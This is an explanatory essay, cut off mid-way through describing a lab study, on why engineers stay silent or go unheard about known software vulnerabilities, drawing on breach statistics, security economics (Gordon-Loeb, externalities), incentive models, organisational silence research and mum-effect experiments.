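# Why software engineers often fail to warn about predictable security failures

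## What counts as a predictable security failure, and where a warning can be lost

Any sizable piece of software contains mistakes. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more broadly to include weak procedures and internal controls. A breach occurs when outsiders obtain data or control that a company never meant to give them. The usual remedy for a vulnerability is a patch, which is replacement code that the software's supplier publishes and each company running the software must install itself.

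Many companies install patches late or never. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's 2026 breach report, 31% of the past year's breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% in the previous edition. The US government keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

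Anyone could have looked those flaws up, but that doesn't prove that someone inside each company knew the flaw was on its machines. A predictable failure is a breach made likely by weaknesses that people inside the organisation already knew about, so someone was in a position to warn of it, even if nobody could have given its date or exact route.

### One server, four steps

In an invented example, an engineer at a hotel-booking company is tracing a slow database query when she finds a server that nobody on her team remembers. It ran a loyalty scheme that the company closed two years ago. It still holds 400,000 customer records and answers requests from the internet, but nobody has installed the security patch that its supplier issued for its web software seven months ago. The 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax began with an unpatched web server. Four things have to happen for the engineer's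 discovery to prevent a breach.

1. Someone notices the weakness. Seeing the server is not enough. The engineer has to connect an old version number with a published flaw, and the flaw with the records behind it. The company's automated scanner never did, because the server was missing from the list of machines to scan.
2. She tells a person with authority. A remark in the team's chat channel doesn't count, and neither does a ticket in a queue that nobody with a budget reads. The right person might be the manager whose department owns the server, or the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the company's security.
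3. That person believes her. The version number is easy to accept; the size of the danger is harder. The manager may reply that nothing has happened in seven months and that the scanner raises a thousand such alarms.
4. The repair gets money and time. The patch will break an old link to the accounting system. Rebuilding the link will take two engineers three weeks, and both have promised to finish the summer booking page by May. Someone has to move that date.

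The company could also delete the records and unplug the machine, which would be the cheapest repair if anyone had the authority to formally close the loyalty scheme. Or management could knowingly leave the flaw in place and record that decision, which is called a risk acceptance. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, recommends that a named person accept unfixed flaws in writing and set a date to review the decision. Sistany argues that once a team defers a flaw, it goes back into the queue behind newer work and rarely gets a second look, so the deferral becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. This is plausible, but Sistany has no count to support it.

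Flaws that pile up in this way form a company's security debt, its stock of known but unrepaired vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025) describes the term as poorly defined and treats security debt as part of technical debt, the accumulated cost of shortcuts in code. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, counts only flaws that have stayed open for more than a year in its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026). By that measure, 82% of organisations have security debt, up from 74% a year before. Half of all flaws are still open after 243 days, and the median organisation can repair about a tenth of its flaws in a month while new ones keep arriving. Firms that pay for scanning are probably not typical, but a scanner had reported every flaw in the count, so each had at least passed the noticing stage.

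With so little capacity, somebody has to choose what to fix first, and official policy now accepts this. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer action on lower-risk ones. Sistany points out that the lowest class has no fixed deadline and waits for the next scheduled major upgrade. The booking company's manager might have forty worse servers to fix first, so a known flaw that stays open is not by itself evidence that anyone kept quiet or refused to listen.

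### Silence and deafness

Suppose the customer records turn up for sale the following spring. Whichever step failed, outsiders would see that the company had a known weakness and didn't repair it, but this could have happened in two quite different ways inside the company.

In one version, the engineer never clearly raised the problem. She wrote "we should tidy up that old box at some point" instead of "anyone can download 400,000 customer records", perhaps because she expected to be given the job of fixing it or because the server had belonged to her own manager. The mum effect is this reluctance to pass bad news to people who could act on it. In the other version, she sent the blunt sentence to the CISO, who thanked her and did nothing. The deaf effect is the failure of decision-makers to act on bad news they already have. This includes both a CISO who doesn't believe the warning and one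 who believes it but never finds the money.

The common claim that "engineers do not warn" doesn't distinguish engineers who never report a problem from those who file four tickets and give up. Researchers have found evidence of both in experiments and interviews, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, legal protection for people who report problems doesn't give a CISO the budget to fix them, and a bigger budget doesn't help if no one reports the problem.

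*A Perspective on the Role of Human Behaviors in Software Development* (Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues, 2023) treats speaking up and keeping silent as separate behaviours with separate causes. It builds on workplace research by Sherf and colleagues, who found that silence depended more on psychological safety (roughly, whether people expect to suffer for speaking) and that speaking up depended more on whether people thought it would have any effect. The paper is a plan for a survey of software teams, so it doesn't settle whether the pattern holds for engineers. If it does, a company could make speaking up safe and still hear few warnings, because its engineers have seen managers fail to act on earlier ones. An investigator looking into a breach might then mistakenly attribute the engineers' silence to fear.

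### Why 200 unlikely events make a likely one

The manager who turns the engineer down can reasonably argue that attackers never exploit most vulnerabilities. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks, found that by the end of 2025 attackers had exploited about 1% of the vulnerabilities published that year. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which uses the same company's data, reports 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. This is equal to 1.4% of the number published in those months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

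The 1.4% compares newly exploited flaws with newly published ones, and these are often different flaws because attackers may start on a flaw months or years after its publication. The median delay was 80 days. The figure may therefore prove too low once attackers have had time to work through the unusually large number of flaws published this year. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites higher, older estimates of 2.6% for 2019 from one security firm and about 6% from another. The share depends on what one counts and how long one waits, but on any of these figures the manager is right about the typical flaw.

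The booking company doesn't have one flaw, though. Say it has 200, that each has a 2% chance of causing a breach within the year, and that they are independent, meaning that the fate of one tells you nothing about the others. A given flaw gets through the year harmlessly with probability 0.98. All 200 do so with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times, which is about 0.018. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

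$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.982,$$

or about 98%. A breach is nearly certain even though each flaw, taken alone, will probably do no harm.

The same arithmetic makes the engineer's warning easy to refuse. Patching her server alone lowers the chance of a breach from 98.24% to 98.21%. Fixing half the backlog lowers it only to 87%, and the company would have to get down to five open flaws to bring it below 10%. A manager who says "that one will be fine" about each of the 200 flaws will be right, on average, 196 times.

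The 98% depends on a 2% chance of a breach per flaw, which is only an illustration. That 2% differs from the share of flaws that are exploited, because the share counts attacks anywhere in the world, and a company can run software with an exploited flaw without being breached. At 0.2% per flaw, the chance of a breach falls to 33%. But a forgotten server that faces the internet and has a flaw that has been public for seven months is surely at greater risk than average.

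The independence assumption matters more, because real flaws share attackers, defences and neglect. Suppose that in four years out of five no competent attacker targets the booking company, and that in the fifth a determined group does, with a 10% chance of success at each flaw. The average chance per flaw is still 2%, but the chance of a breach in any one year drops from 98% to about 20%, because the successful attacks all fall in the bad year. In the extreme case, where either all 200 flaws are exploited in a year or none are, it is just 2%. Bunching also makes a breach worse, since an intruder who gets in through one flaw can use the next to reach further. Even at 20% a year, the chance of at least one breach over ten years is 89% if the years are independent.

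There is also a bias in the other direction. Teams fix the easy flaws first, and Sistany argues that the harder ones left behind tend to be mistakes in the basic design, such as one part of a system trusting another that it shouldn't. Those are often the flaws attackers value most. Sistany concedes that the link between how hard a flaw is to fix and how useful it is to an attacker is loose, since a bug in code that reads untrusted files can be easy to fix and still very useful. But if the link holds at all, the flaws in an old backlog are more dangerous than a random 200.

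Predicting which flaw attackers will exploit is harder. The standard forecasting system, EPSS, estimates the probability that each published vulnerability will be exploited within the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared those forecasts with the US government's list of exploited flaws and found that fewer than 20% of the listed flaws had ever scored above 50% before they were added, and that 22.4% had no score at all before their exploitation became known. Exploitation is rare, so 50% is a high threshold, and even a 10% score is well above the norm. Still, an engineer can't be expected to say which server attackers will choose or when, only that the backlog is large and some of it faces the internet.

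### The civil engineer's seal

Other engineers also find dangers that their employers would rather not pay to remove, and some of them have legal backing. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), a template from the council of US engineering licensing boards, sets out the duties of a licensed engineer, such as a civil engineer who designs a footbridge. Her "first and foremost responsibility" is to the health, safety and welfare of the public. If someone overrules her judgement and the public is in danger, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Her duty of confidentiality does not apply where the law or the rules require disclosure. States turn the template into binding rules. In Idaho, for example, an overruled engineer must explain the possible consequences to the employer or client and, where appropriate, notify the licensing board.

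She also has something close to a veto, because final drawings that go to a client or a public agency must carry her signature and seal, and she may seal only work that meets accepted standards and safeguards the public. An employer who overrules her has to find another licensed engineer to take charge of the work and sign it. The duty to notify requires her to take a warning to someone with authority, and she can delay the project by withholding her seal. The rules alone don't show how often engineers follow them.

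The engineer at the booking company has no seal and no licensing board to write to. The United States did try to license software engineers. Texas was first, in 1998, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018), which later helped develop a national exam that opened in 2013. Five sittings had drawn 81 candidates by February 2018, when NCEES decided to end the exam, and the last sitting was in April 2019. Most programmers can work without a licence, so low turnout was to be expected and is little evidence of how a compulsory licence would do.

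A seal would be hard to apply to software in any case. The loyalty server never had an equivalent of a footbridge's final drawing, because programmers changed it every few weeks for years. Its flaw was in an outside supplier's component and came to light after everyone had stopped looking. The duty to notify would be much easier to apply to software than the duty to sign.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) publishes a code of ethics for computing professionals, including software engineers. Under the code, an engineer has a duty to speak up when she sees that a system could cause harm. If those in charge do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but she should first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reporting can itself do harm. On paper, the code covers both the engineer who is tempted to keep quiet and the one whose CISO has ignored her.

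ACM's enforcement of its code is weak. Its procedures apply only to its own members, complaints must normally be filed within 180 days of the alleged violation, and the society may decline any of them. By Veracode's figures, half of all flaws are still open at 243 days, so a breach could easily come after the usual deadline for complaining about the ignored warning. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. An expelled member can still work as a programmer, whereas a licensing board can take away a civil engineer's right to practise. ACM also treats retaliation against people who report violations as a violation of the code, but this rule binds only members, and the engineer's manager need not be one.

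## What theory predicts about companies and individual engineers

An engineer without a seal has to persuade her company to act, and the company may understand her warning but have no financial reason to act on it. Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives caused at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings did. A common view around 2000 was that insecurity was a technical problem, which better firewalls, access controls and testing tools would solve.

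Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, took his best evidence from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Economists call this moral hazard: people take less care when someone else bears the loss. The comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks differed in other ways too, but US banks' lower spending rules out the explanation that they bought more protection.

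An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. In an example Anderson credits to the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals using that machine to attack Amazon. The hotel-booking company with the forgotten server is in a similar position. If the 400,000 customer records leak, the customers will spend the following months dealing with fraud, and most will never learn which company lost their details.

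Customers can't punish careless companies because they can't tell which ones are careless. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so buyers learn to expect a bad one and the price drops to $1,000. Security is similarly hard to judge from outside. A booking site that spends heavily on it looks just like one that doesn't, so it can't charge more for a room.

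Companies also profit from reaching the market early. Software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and the first product to gain many users may keep them for years. Anderson therefore considers the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets.

In *National Security Risks of Late-Stage Capitalism* (2021), Bruce Schneier applies the same reasoning to SolarWinds, whose network-management software gave attackers a way into the systems of some 18,000 customers in 2020. The customers couldn't judge the product's security, and they had already paid by the time any of them noticed a problem. A security adviser to the company said he quit after it ignored his recommendations. Schneier infers that SolarWinds underspent on security to save money. That is plausible, but the adviser's account of why he left doesn't show how managers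 weighed his advice.

### A fix that pays for everyone except the company

Say that a full repair programme would cost the booking company $1m a year and would cut its yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 2%. A breach would cost the company $4m and outsiders, mostly its customers, another $16m. The programme lowers the chance of a breach by eight percentage points, so the company's expected saving each year is

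$$(0.10 - 0.02) \times \$4\text{m} = \$0.32\text{m},$$

while the saving to everyone together is

$$(0.10 - 0.02) \times \$20\text{m} = \$1.6\text{m}.$$

Society would gain a net $0.6m every year, but the company would lose $0.68m, so it declines. It would still decline if the engineer explained every number correctly and her manager believed them all.

A more alarming warning might not help either. With only $4m of its own at stake, the company will pay for the programme only if it cuts the chance of a breach by at least 25 percentage points. If the engineer shows that the present risk is 20%, twice what everyone thought, the saving rises to $0.72m and the company still refuses. At 30%, the saving is $1.12m and the company agrees. If the risk stayed at 10%, the company would approve the same programme if a breach cost it at least $12.5m of the $20m damage.

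These figures are invented. The company's $4m is in a realistic range, since Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) report in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* that IBM put the average cost of a breach at nearly $5m in 2024. The $16m for outsiders is much harder to check, and the conclusion depends on it. If outsiders lost only $4m, the programme would save society $0.64m but cost $1m, and the company would be right to refuse it.

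### How much security is worth buying

Most companies can choose how much to spend on security, not just whether to spend. The standard model of that choice comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). In the model, a company has one set of information to protect, such as a customer list. An attack occurs with probability $t$ and succeeds with probability $v$, which the paper calls the vulnerability. A successful attack costs the company $\lambda$. With no further spending, the expected loss is $vL$, where $L = t\lambda$.

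The company can spend an extra amount $z$ on security, which lowers an attack's chance of success from $v$ to $S(z,v)$. The expected net benefit is the loss avoided minus the money spent:

$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z.$$

Gordon and Loeb assume that a system with no vulnerability stays that way, and that spending nothing leaves the vulnerability at $v$. Each extra dollar lowers the chance of a successful attack, but by less than the dollar before it, and enough money can bring that chance as close to zero as one likes. They also assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes and would not pay extra to avoid a rare disaster. The company should then keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

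$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}\,L = 1.$$

For one simple choice of $S$, in which the first $100,000 halves the chance of a successful attack, Gordon and Loeb set $L$ at $400,000. If every attack would succeed, the company should spend $100,000 and accept the remaining half of the risk. If half of attacks would succeed, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best spending is about $41,000. If a quarter of attacks would succeed, the expected loss is still $100,000, but the company should spend nothing, because the first dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar and each later dollar reduces it by less. A company that follows this advice exactly will therefore leave some known weaknesses unfixed.

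Another choice of $S$ makes badly exposed systems very expensive to protect. Spending then makes sense only in a middle range of vulnerability, and with the same $L$ the company should spend nothing on any system that attackers would get into more than about 70% of the time. Under these assumptions, an engineer who reports that a server is wide open weakens her case for protecting it.

Gordon and Loeb prove that, for the two families of functions they study, the best spending never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss. They left open whether this ceiling holds more generally. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it does not, by constructing a function that meets all their conditions and makes it worth spending close to 50%. Relaxing one technical condition about smoothness raises the figure to close to 100%. Willemson also sees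 no reason to assume that either of the original families describes a real system, so a manager who turns down a request because it exceeds 37% is relying on a limit that may not apply.

The ceiling also assumes that a company can buy security in small amounts, but the booking company's $1m programme is all or nothing. It would cost half of the $2m that everyone together can expect to lose each year. That is well above 37%, yet the programme would still be worth buying on their behalf. The company's own expected loss is $0.4m, and spending $1m to avoid that would not be worthwhile under any version of the model.

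Gordon and Loeb define $\lambda$ as the loss to the firm, so harm to customers counts only if it leads to lost sales or legal costs. They also take $v$ as given, though they concede that there is no simple procedure for finding it. The engineer who found the server may have the company's best estimate of $v$. If she keeps quiet, her managers can apply the formula correctly and still get the wrong answer.

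Another limitation of the original model is that the company decides only once how much to spend. Callegaro and colleagues address this with a model in which attacks come in bursts, because each attack raises the chance of another soon afterwards, and protection loses its value with age. They find that a company does better if it raises spending as attacks arrive than if it fixes a level in advance. A refusal to spend that made sense when attacks were rare may therefore be a mistake a few months later. But their decision-maker sees every attack as it happens, whereas a chief executive usually learns of an attack only when someone reports it. The model also leaves out the capability trap, in which urgent repairs take time from prevention and so cause more urgent repairs.

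### The engineer's own sum

Gordon and Loeb also say their model omits possible conflicts of interest between senior managers and the CISO. Such conflicts arise lower in the company too. *Not getting incentives right can kill a security initiative*, a newsletter article for security professionals, suggests looking at what gets people promoted and what gets them fired. It argues that these incentives give engineers reason to ship quickly and IT staff reason to close tickets, while only the CISO has a personal reason to reduce risk. The article is an opinion piece without data, but it describes the engineer's incentives clearly enough to assign numbers to them.

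If she keeps quiet about the server, she pays only if there is a breach and somebody traces it back to her. Her expected cost is

$$\text{chance of breach} \times \text{chance that blame reaches her} \times \text{size of the blame}.$$

If she is blamed for a breach, she loses her job and her good name, which we can count as a loss of 100. If the chance of a breach during her time at the company is 0.3, and the chance that she is then blamed is 0.05 because few people know she ever saw the server, her expected loss from staying silent is 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5.

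If she warns, she immediately annoys the manager whose team would have to delay the summer booking page, which is a loss to her of 5. There is a 0.2 chance that the company acts, in which case she gets credit worth 2. The credit is small because if the breach is prevented, nobody can show that it would have happened. Her expected loss from warning is therefore 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.6, about three times her loss from staying silent.

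If the chance that blame reaches the engineer is 0.2 instead of 0.05, her expected loss from silence is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, and she should speak. Speaking becomes the better choice when that chance rises above about 0.15. A company could raise it that far without threatening anyone, for example by naming one owner for each server. If blame lands at random on one of the people who know about a flaw, each faces a 0.05 chance when 20 people know and a 0.2 chance when five do.

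Better listening has surprisingly little effect in this calculation. Even if she were certain that the company would act, her net loss from warning would be 5 − 2 = 3, twice her loss from staying silent. Managers would have to reward her far more generously, or reduce the friction from 5 to below 1.9. These numbers are illustrative, and a different set could make the chance of being heeded matter most. Still, the example shows that a company can have an attentive CISO and give its engineers good reason to keep quiet.

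An engineer also has a selfish reason to warn. The calculation assumes that she escapes blame if she has warned, and a dated email is the obvious way to prove that she did. The email can protect her even if nobody acts on it, so she may care more about having sent it than about what happens next. Suppose she sends two mild lines to a shared mailbox, which reduces the friction to 1 and the chance of action to 0.02. Her expected loss is then 1 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.96. This is less than the 1.5 for silence, so she will send the mild email even though she wouldn't send a blunt warning.

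Anderson describes managers who play safe in much the same way. They buy security products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because nobody gets fired for choosing a famous brand. An emailed warning protects its sender better than a conversation does, but it can also cause more friction. Once a manager has the warning in writing, he bears some of the blame for a later breach, and he may resent the sender for it.

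The engineer's calculation leaves out the company's $4m and the customers' $16m. An engineer who would feel more than 3.1 units of guilt about staying silent would warn even with the original numbers. Many engineers would probably feel that much guilt, so if they stay silent, something else must explain it.

### Silence that incentives don't explain

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argue that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems on a wide scale. They treat this silence as a property of the whole group, while the model of an engineer weighing whether to speak up treats it as a series of private decisions. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they write that employees tend to believe speaking up would bring trouble and make no difference.

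In a survey of 845 line managers, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In interviews with working MBA students, 85% said they had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. The second figure is less dramatic than it looks, because it includes anyone who had felt this way even once in their career. Neither group consisted of software engineers.

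Researchers disagree about whether employees stay silent more often out of fear or because they believe speaking up would change nothing. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from a range of industries, according to the Institute for Public Relations. NYU Stern's *Research in the News* reports that this belief was only the third most common reason for silence. SIOP, the US society for workplace psychologists, points to more recent evidence that apathy may be more common than fear.

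Futility has little effect on the engineer's calculation. If the chance of being heeded falls from 0.2 to zero, the expected loss from warning rises only from 4.6 to 5. But the calculation leaves out any wish to see the problem fixed. Employees who give futility as their reason for staying silent evidently have that wish in mind, not lost credit.

The sum also describes a single decision, whereas people learn from earlier ones. Suppose the engineer puts the chance that managers will act at 0.2 because they acted on one of her five past warnings. If they ignore her next four, her estimate drops to one in nine, or 0.11. Colleagues who watched will lower their estimates too, without having sent a warning themselves, and new recruits will hear about it. This may be how private disappointment turns into the shared silence that Morrison and Milliken describe. Silence may also reinforce itself through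 burnout. Sánchez-Gordón and Akbar cite a study that surveyed employees four times and found that silence and burnout each led to more of the other.

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. It differs from the sharing of blame among 20 people because the engineer may sincerely want the server fixed but assume that one of the other 19 has already reported it. If all 20 assume this, nobody reports the problem. Software makes the assumption easy because each team owns one part of a system and can believe that a flaw belongs to another team. Naming an owner for each server removes this reason for silence and also concentrates the blame.

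People can also stop seeing a danger as a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan argued that people followed their organisation's rules while the group's idea of what was normal shifted a little at a time. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

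Seven months without a breach can reassure people about an unpatched server more than they should. Suppose a manager thinks the company's yearly breach risk is equally likely to be 10% or 2%. The probability of five years without a breach is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ if the risk is 10% and $0.98^5 \approx 0.90$ if it is 2%. After five such years, the manager should raise the probability that the risk is 2% from 50% to only about 60%, which is too small a change to justify feeling safe.

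Vaughan's explanation is hard to test from outside, since a manager who has stopped seeing a danger and one who has decided to gamble on it leave similar records. But the two problems need different remedies. Raising the penalty for silence, for example, would not lead an engineer to speak up if they no longer think there is anything to report.

In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) goes further and denies that incentives are the main obstacle. The paper covers ethical problems in software, including privacy, and argues that even a willing engineer and a willing manager can fail to get a concern considered in a decision. Developers know how a system behaves, while managers know who uses it and under which laws. A developer might know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but think of this only as a way to make the system faster.

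Gogoll describes four things that can happen when a developer does see the problem and speaks up. Managers may reframe the concern as a narrow technical task. They may send it to the legal or compliance department, which doesn't understand how the system works. They may tell the developer that ethics is not an engineer's job. Eventually developers expect one of these responses and stop raising concerns. In one of Gogoll's examples, an engineer at an insurer notices that neighbourhood data is bringing race into the company's prices. Management asks for a statistical analysis and refers the matter to the lawyers, who advise caution, and the company keeps using the data.

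This fits the engineer at the booking company rather well. Her manager trusts her on the version number but discounts her estimate of the danger, because business risk is supposed to be his subject. Other parts of the argument apply less well to security. Security has a shared vocabulary of numbered flaws and severity scores, so engineers are more likely to recognise a problem in an unpatched server than in a data-retention setting. Gogoll's argument is also conceptual and rests on other people's studies.

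This explanation also leaves room for incentives. A manager who sends a concern to the legal department avoids delaying a product, so an outsider can't tell whether he misunderstood the concern or found it convenient to pass on. Gogoll himself makes the futility argument when he calls silence a rational adaptation once managers have dismissed enough concerns.

Gogoll also claims that no single reform can close the gap. In his numerical example, a decision raises ten ethical issues. Staff are in a position to see six of them, recognise three and get one taken seriously. If managers took seriously every issue that staff recognised, they would consider three instead of one. Staff would still miss the other seven, so Gogoll is right that the gap would remain, but a single reform that tripled the number of issues taken seriously would be well worth having.

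### When ignoring a warning is the right decision

An economist could argue that leaving known flaws unrepaired is often good management. If the booking company's programme cost $2m a year instead of $1m, it would still save everyone together only $1.6m, so buying it would waste $0.4m a year. Without the programme, the company would keep its 10% risk and would probably have a breach eventually. Investigators would then find the engineer's email, and the decision would look terrible even though it had been correct.

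Warnings also take time to handle. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs. An attacker testing in their spare time finds one in a year. A defender with far greater resources finds 100,000, but there is only a 10% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. The supplier receives 100,000 accurate reports. Reading them at an hour each would keep about 55 people busy for a year. Anderson expects the supplier to start filtering out the sender.

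So honest engineers who each report everything they find can produce the deaf effect even when managers aren't careless. The effect gets worse if some engineers write warnings mainly to protect themselves. Every trivial warning makes it slightly less likely that someone reads a serious one, which is also an externality, but one that engineers impose on each other.

The objection shows that an unrepaired flaw isn't proof of negligence, but it doesn't excuse the company in the original example, where the repair cost $1m and was worth $1.6m. A manager there who says "we accepted the risk" has accepted $4m of it for the company and $16m for other people without asking them.

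LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, did warn its users. In April 2026 an administrator posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, the day after Anthropic announced its AI model Claude Mythos and a large number of previously unknown vulnerabilities that the model had found. The administrator told users that a small team ran the site, that its choices "marginally favor speed over security", and that they should not keep highly sensitive information in drafts or private messages. The administrator also listed what a breach could expose, from email addresses to voting histories, and advised anyone who had ever sent a password or access key through the site to replace it.

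The administrator had no immediate plans to change anything. The site held little that criminals could sell, and rebuilding it to let users permanently delete their data would take many months of engineering. The team might pay for a security audit if the price fell far enough, and Gordon and Loeb's model would produce that sort of threshold. The notice also removes part of the problem in Akerlof's car market, because users who know the security is weak can decide what to entrust to the site.

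The notice can't do this for messages that people sent before they read it. One commenter called the notice too complacent and pointed out that nobody can reverse a leak. The commenter proposed emailing users a copy of their old messages and then deleting them from the site, adding that the other person in each conversation also had an interest in keeping it private. A member of the team replied that users would find this annoying, and put the chance of someone hacking the site and publishing everyone's messages below 5%. Neither side estimated how much such a leak would harm the people who wrote the messages, and the probability alone isn't enough to decide whether deletion is worth the annoyance.

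They came close to a compromise in which the site would quickly adopt the deletion plan if other platforms began to leak private messages. This would give the team a reason to reopen the decision, which teams never get for most deferred flaws. But if attacks come in bursts, as Callegaro and colleagues assume, the team may have little time between the first leak elsewhere and an attack on its own site.

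## Laboratory experiments on reporting bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people for what was supposedly a comparison of deodorants. While they worked, the participants overheard a message that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home immediately, in one version for very good news and in the other for very bad news. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted to rule out other reasons for keeping quiet, such as an expected punishment for delivering the message. Even so, participants were more reluctant to pass on the bad news than the good news. Rosen and Tesser called this the mum effect, from "keeping Mum about Unpleasant Messages".

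The engineer at the hotel-booking company may therefore feel some reluctance before she even thinks about her career, a deterrent she left out of her private calculation.

O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

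People who do deliver bad news tend to delay it. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, had 165 participants give a friend or a stranger the score from a fake test, and timed how long they took to start. They waited longer when the score was low, and whether the other person was a friend made no clear difference. In a further experiment with 114 people and three possible scores, the delay grew steadily as the score fell. People hesitated longer before giving an average score than a high one, so part of the usual gap between good and bad news comes from eagerness to share good news.

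Researchers disagree about whether people hesitate to share bad news because they dislike upsetting the other person or because they fear that the other person will think badly of them. Most earlier experiments supported the second explanation, but most also involved strangers. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result. Average reluctance to share it was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Dibble then estimated how strongly each of three fears predicted reluctance when the other two were held constant. A rise of one standard deviation in fear of distressing the friend was associated with a rise of 0.79 standard deviations in reluctance, compared with 0.12 for fear of blame.

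That comparison probably exaggerates how considerate people are. It pooled students who had good news with those who had bad news, and the students with good news had no reason to worry about distressing their friend. The 0.79 therefore partly reflects whether the news was bad. When Dibble asked how likely students were to tell the friend, the figures for the two fears were closer, at −0.29 and −0.15. The engineer's manager also isn't a close friend and may decide her next pay rise.

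The students' reluctance to tell the friend was a poor predictor of how likely they said they were to do it. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for 53% of the variation in reluctance, but only 11% of the variation in stated likelihood.

### Three judgements before a report

Business researchers took up the mum effect because staff on failing software projects often knew about the trouble long before senior managers did. Several of their experiments use a model of whistle-blowing that Dozier and Miceli adapted from research on why bystanders do or don't help in an emergency. As *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) describes the model, a person who has noticed a problem first judges whether somebody ought to report it, then whether reporting it is their own responsibility. The more responsible they feel, the more willing they should be to report it.

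The engineer could get past the first judgement but stop at the next if she assumes that reporting the forgotten server is another team's job. According to the model, persuading her of the danger will then do little good unless it also makes her feel responsible for reporting the server.

In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001), Smith, Keil and Depledge tested the model with a role-play about a troubled software project. They varied how much damage the project's failure would do if the participant kept quiet, and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. They then measured reluctance to report the problem inside and outside the company. According to Park, the model explained 24% of the variation in participants' answers. Researchers then looked for other influences that might explain the rest.

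Mark Keil, who worked on the 2001 experiment and later supervised Park, tested two of these with other colleagues. One was organisational climate, or whether a company tends to reward or punish people who report bad news. The other was information asymmetry, or roughly whether an employee can hide the bad news from managers. Climate affected whether participants felt personally responsible for reporting, and information asymmetry affected whether they thought anyone ought to report at all. The expanded model explained 38% of the variation.

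In *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*, Park and Keil (2009) tested Morrison and Milliken's theory of organisational silence by writing eight versions of a company. The versions differed in whether the company centralised decisions and lacked formal channels for criticism, whether managers reacted badly to dissent, and whether top managers differed from their staff in characteristics such as age, sex and race. All three factors contributed to a climate of silence, which made participants less willing to report. Adding a reporting channel therefore solves only part of the problem if managers still react badly to bad news.

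### Whose fault it is and how soon it matters

Keil's group also ran a role-play in the United States and South Korea in which some participants could shift the blame for a project's trouble. Being able to shift blame had a statistically significant effect on Americans' willingness to report the trouble, but not on Koreans'. When participants couldn't shift blame, the two groups did not differ significantly. These results are a reason not to assume that American findings hold everywhere, although a significant effect in one country and a non-significant one in the other doesn't prove that the countries differ.

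Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, studied blame more directly. The participants were 159 undergraduates at an American university, with an average age of about 23. Each imagined working on a program and finding serious defects in one of its two main parts. In half of the scenarios, an outside supplier had written the faulty part and was contractually responsible for any delay. In the other half, the participant was responsible for the faulty part. The program was due to the customer in either one month or twelve. All participants read that they could lose their jobs if they reported the problem and the company found them responsible for a delay.

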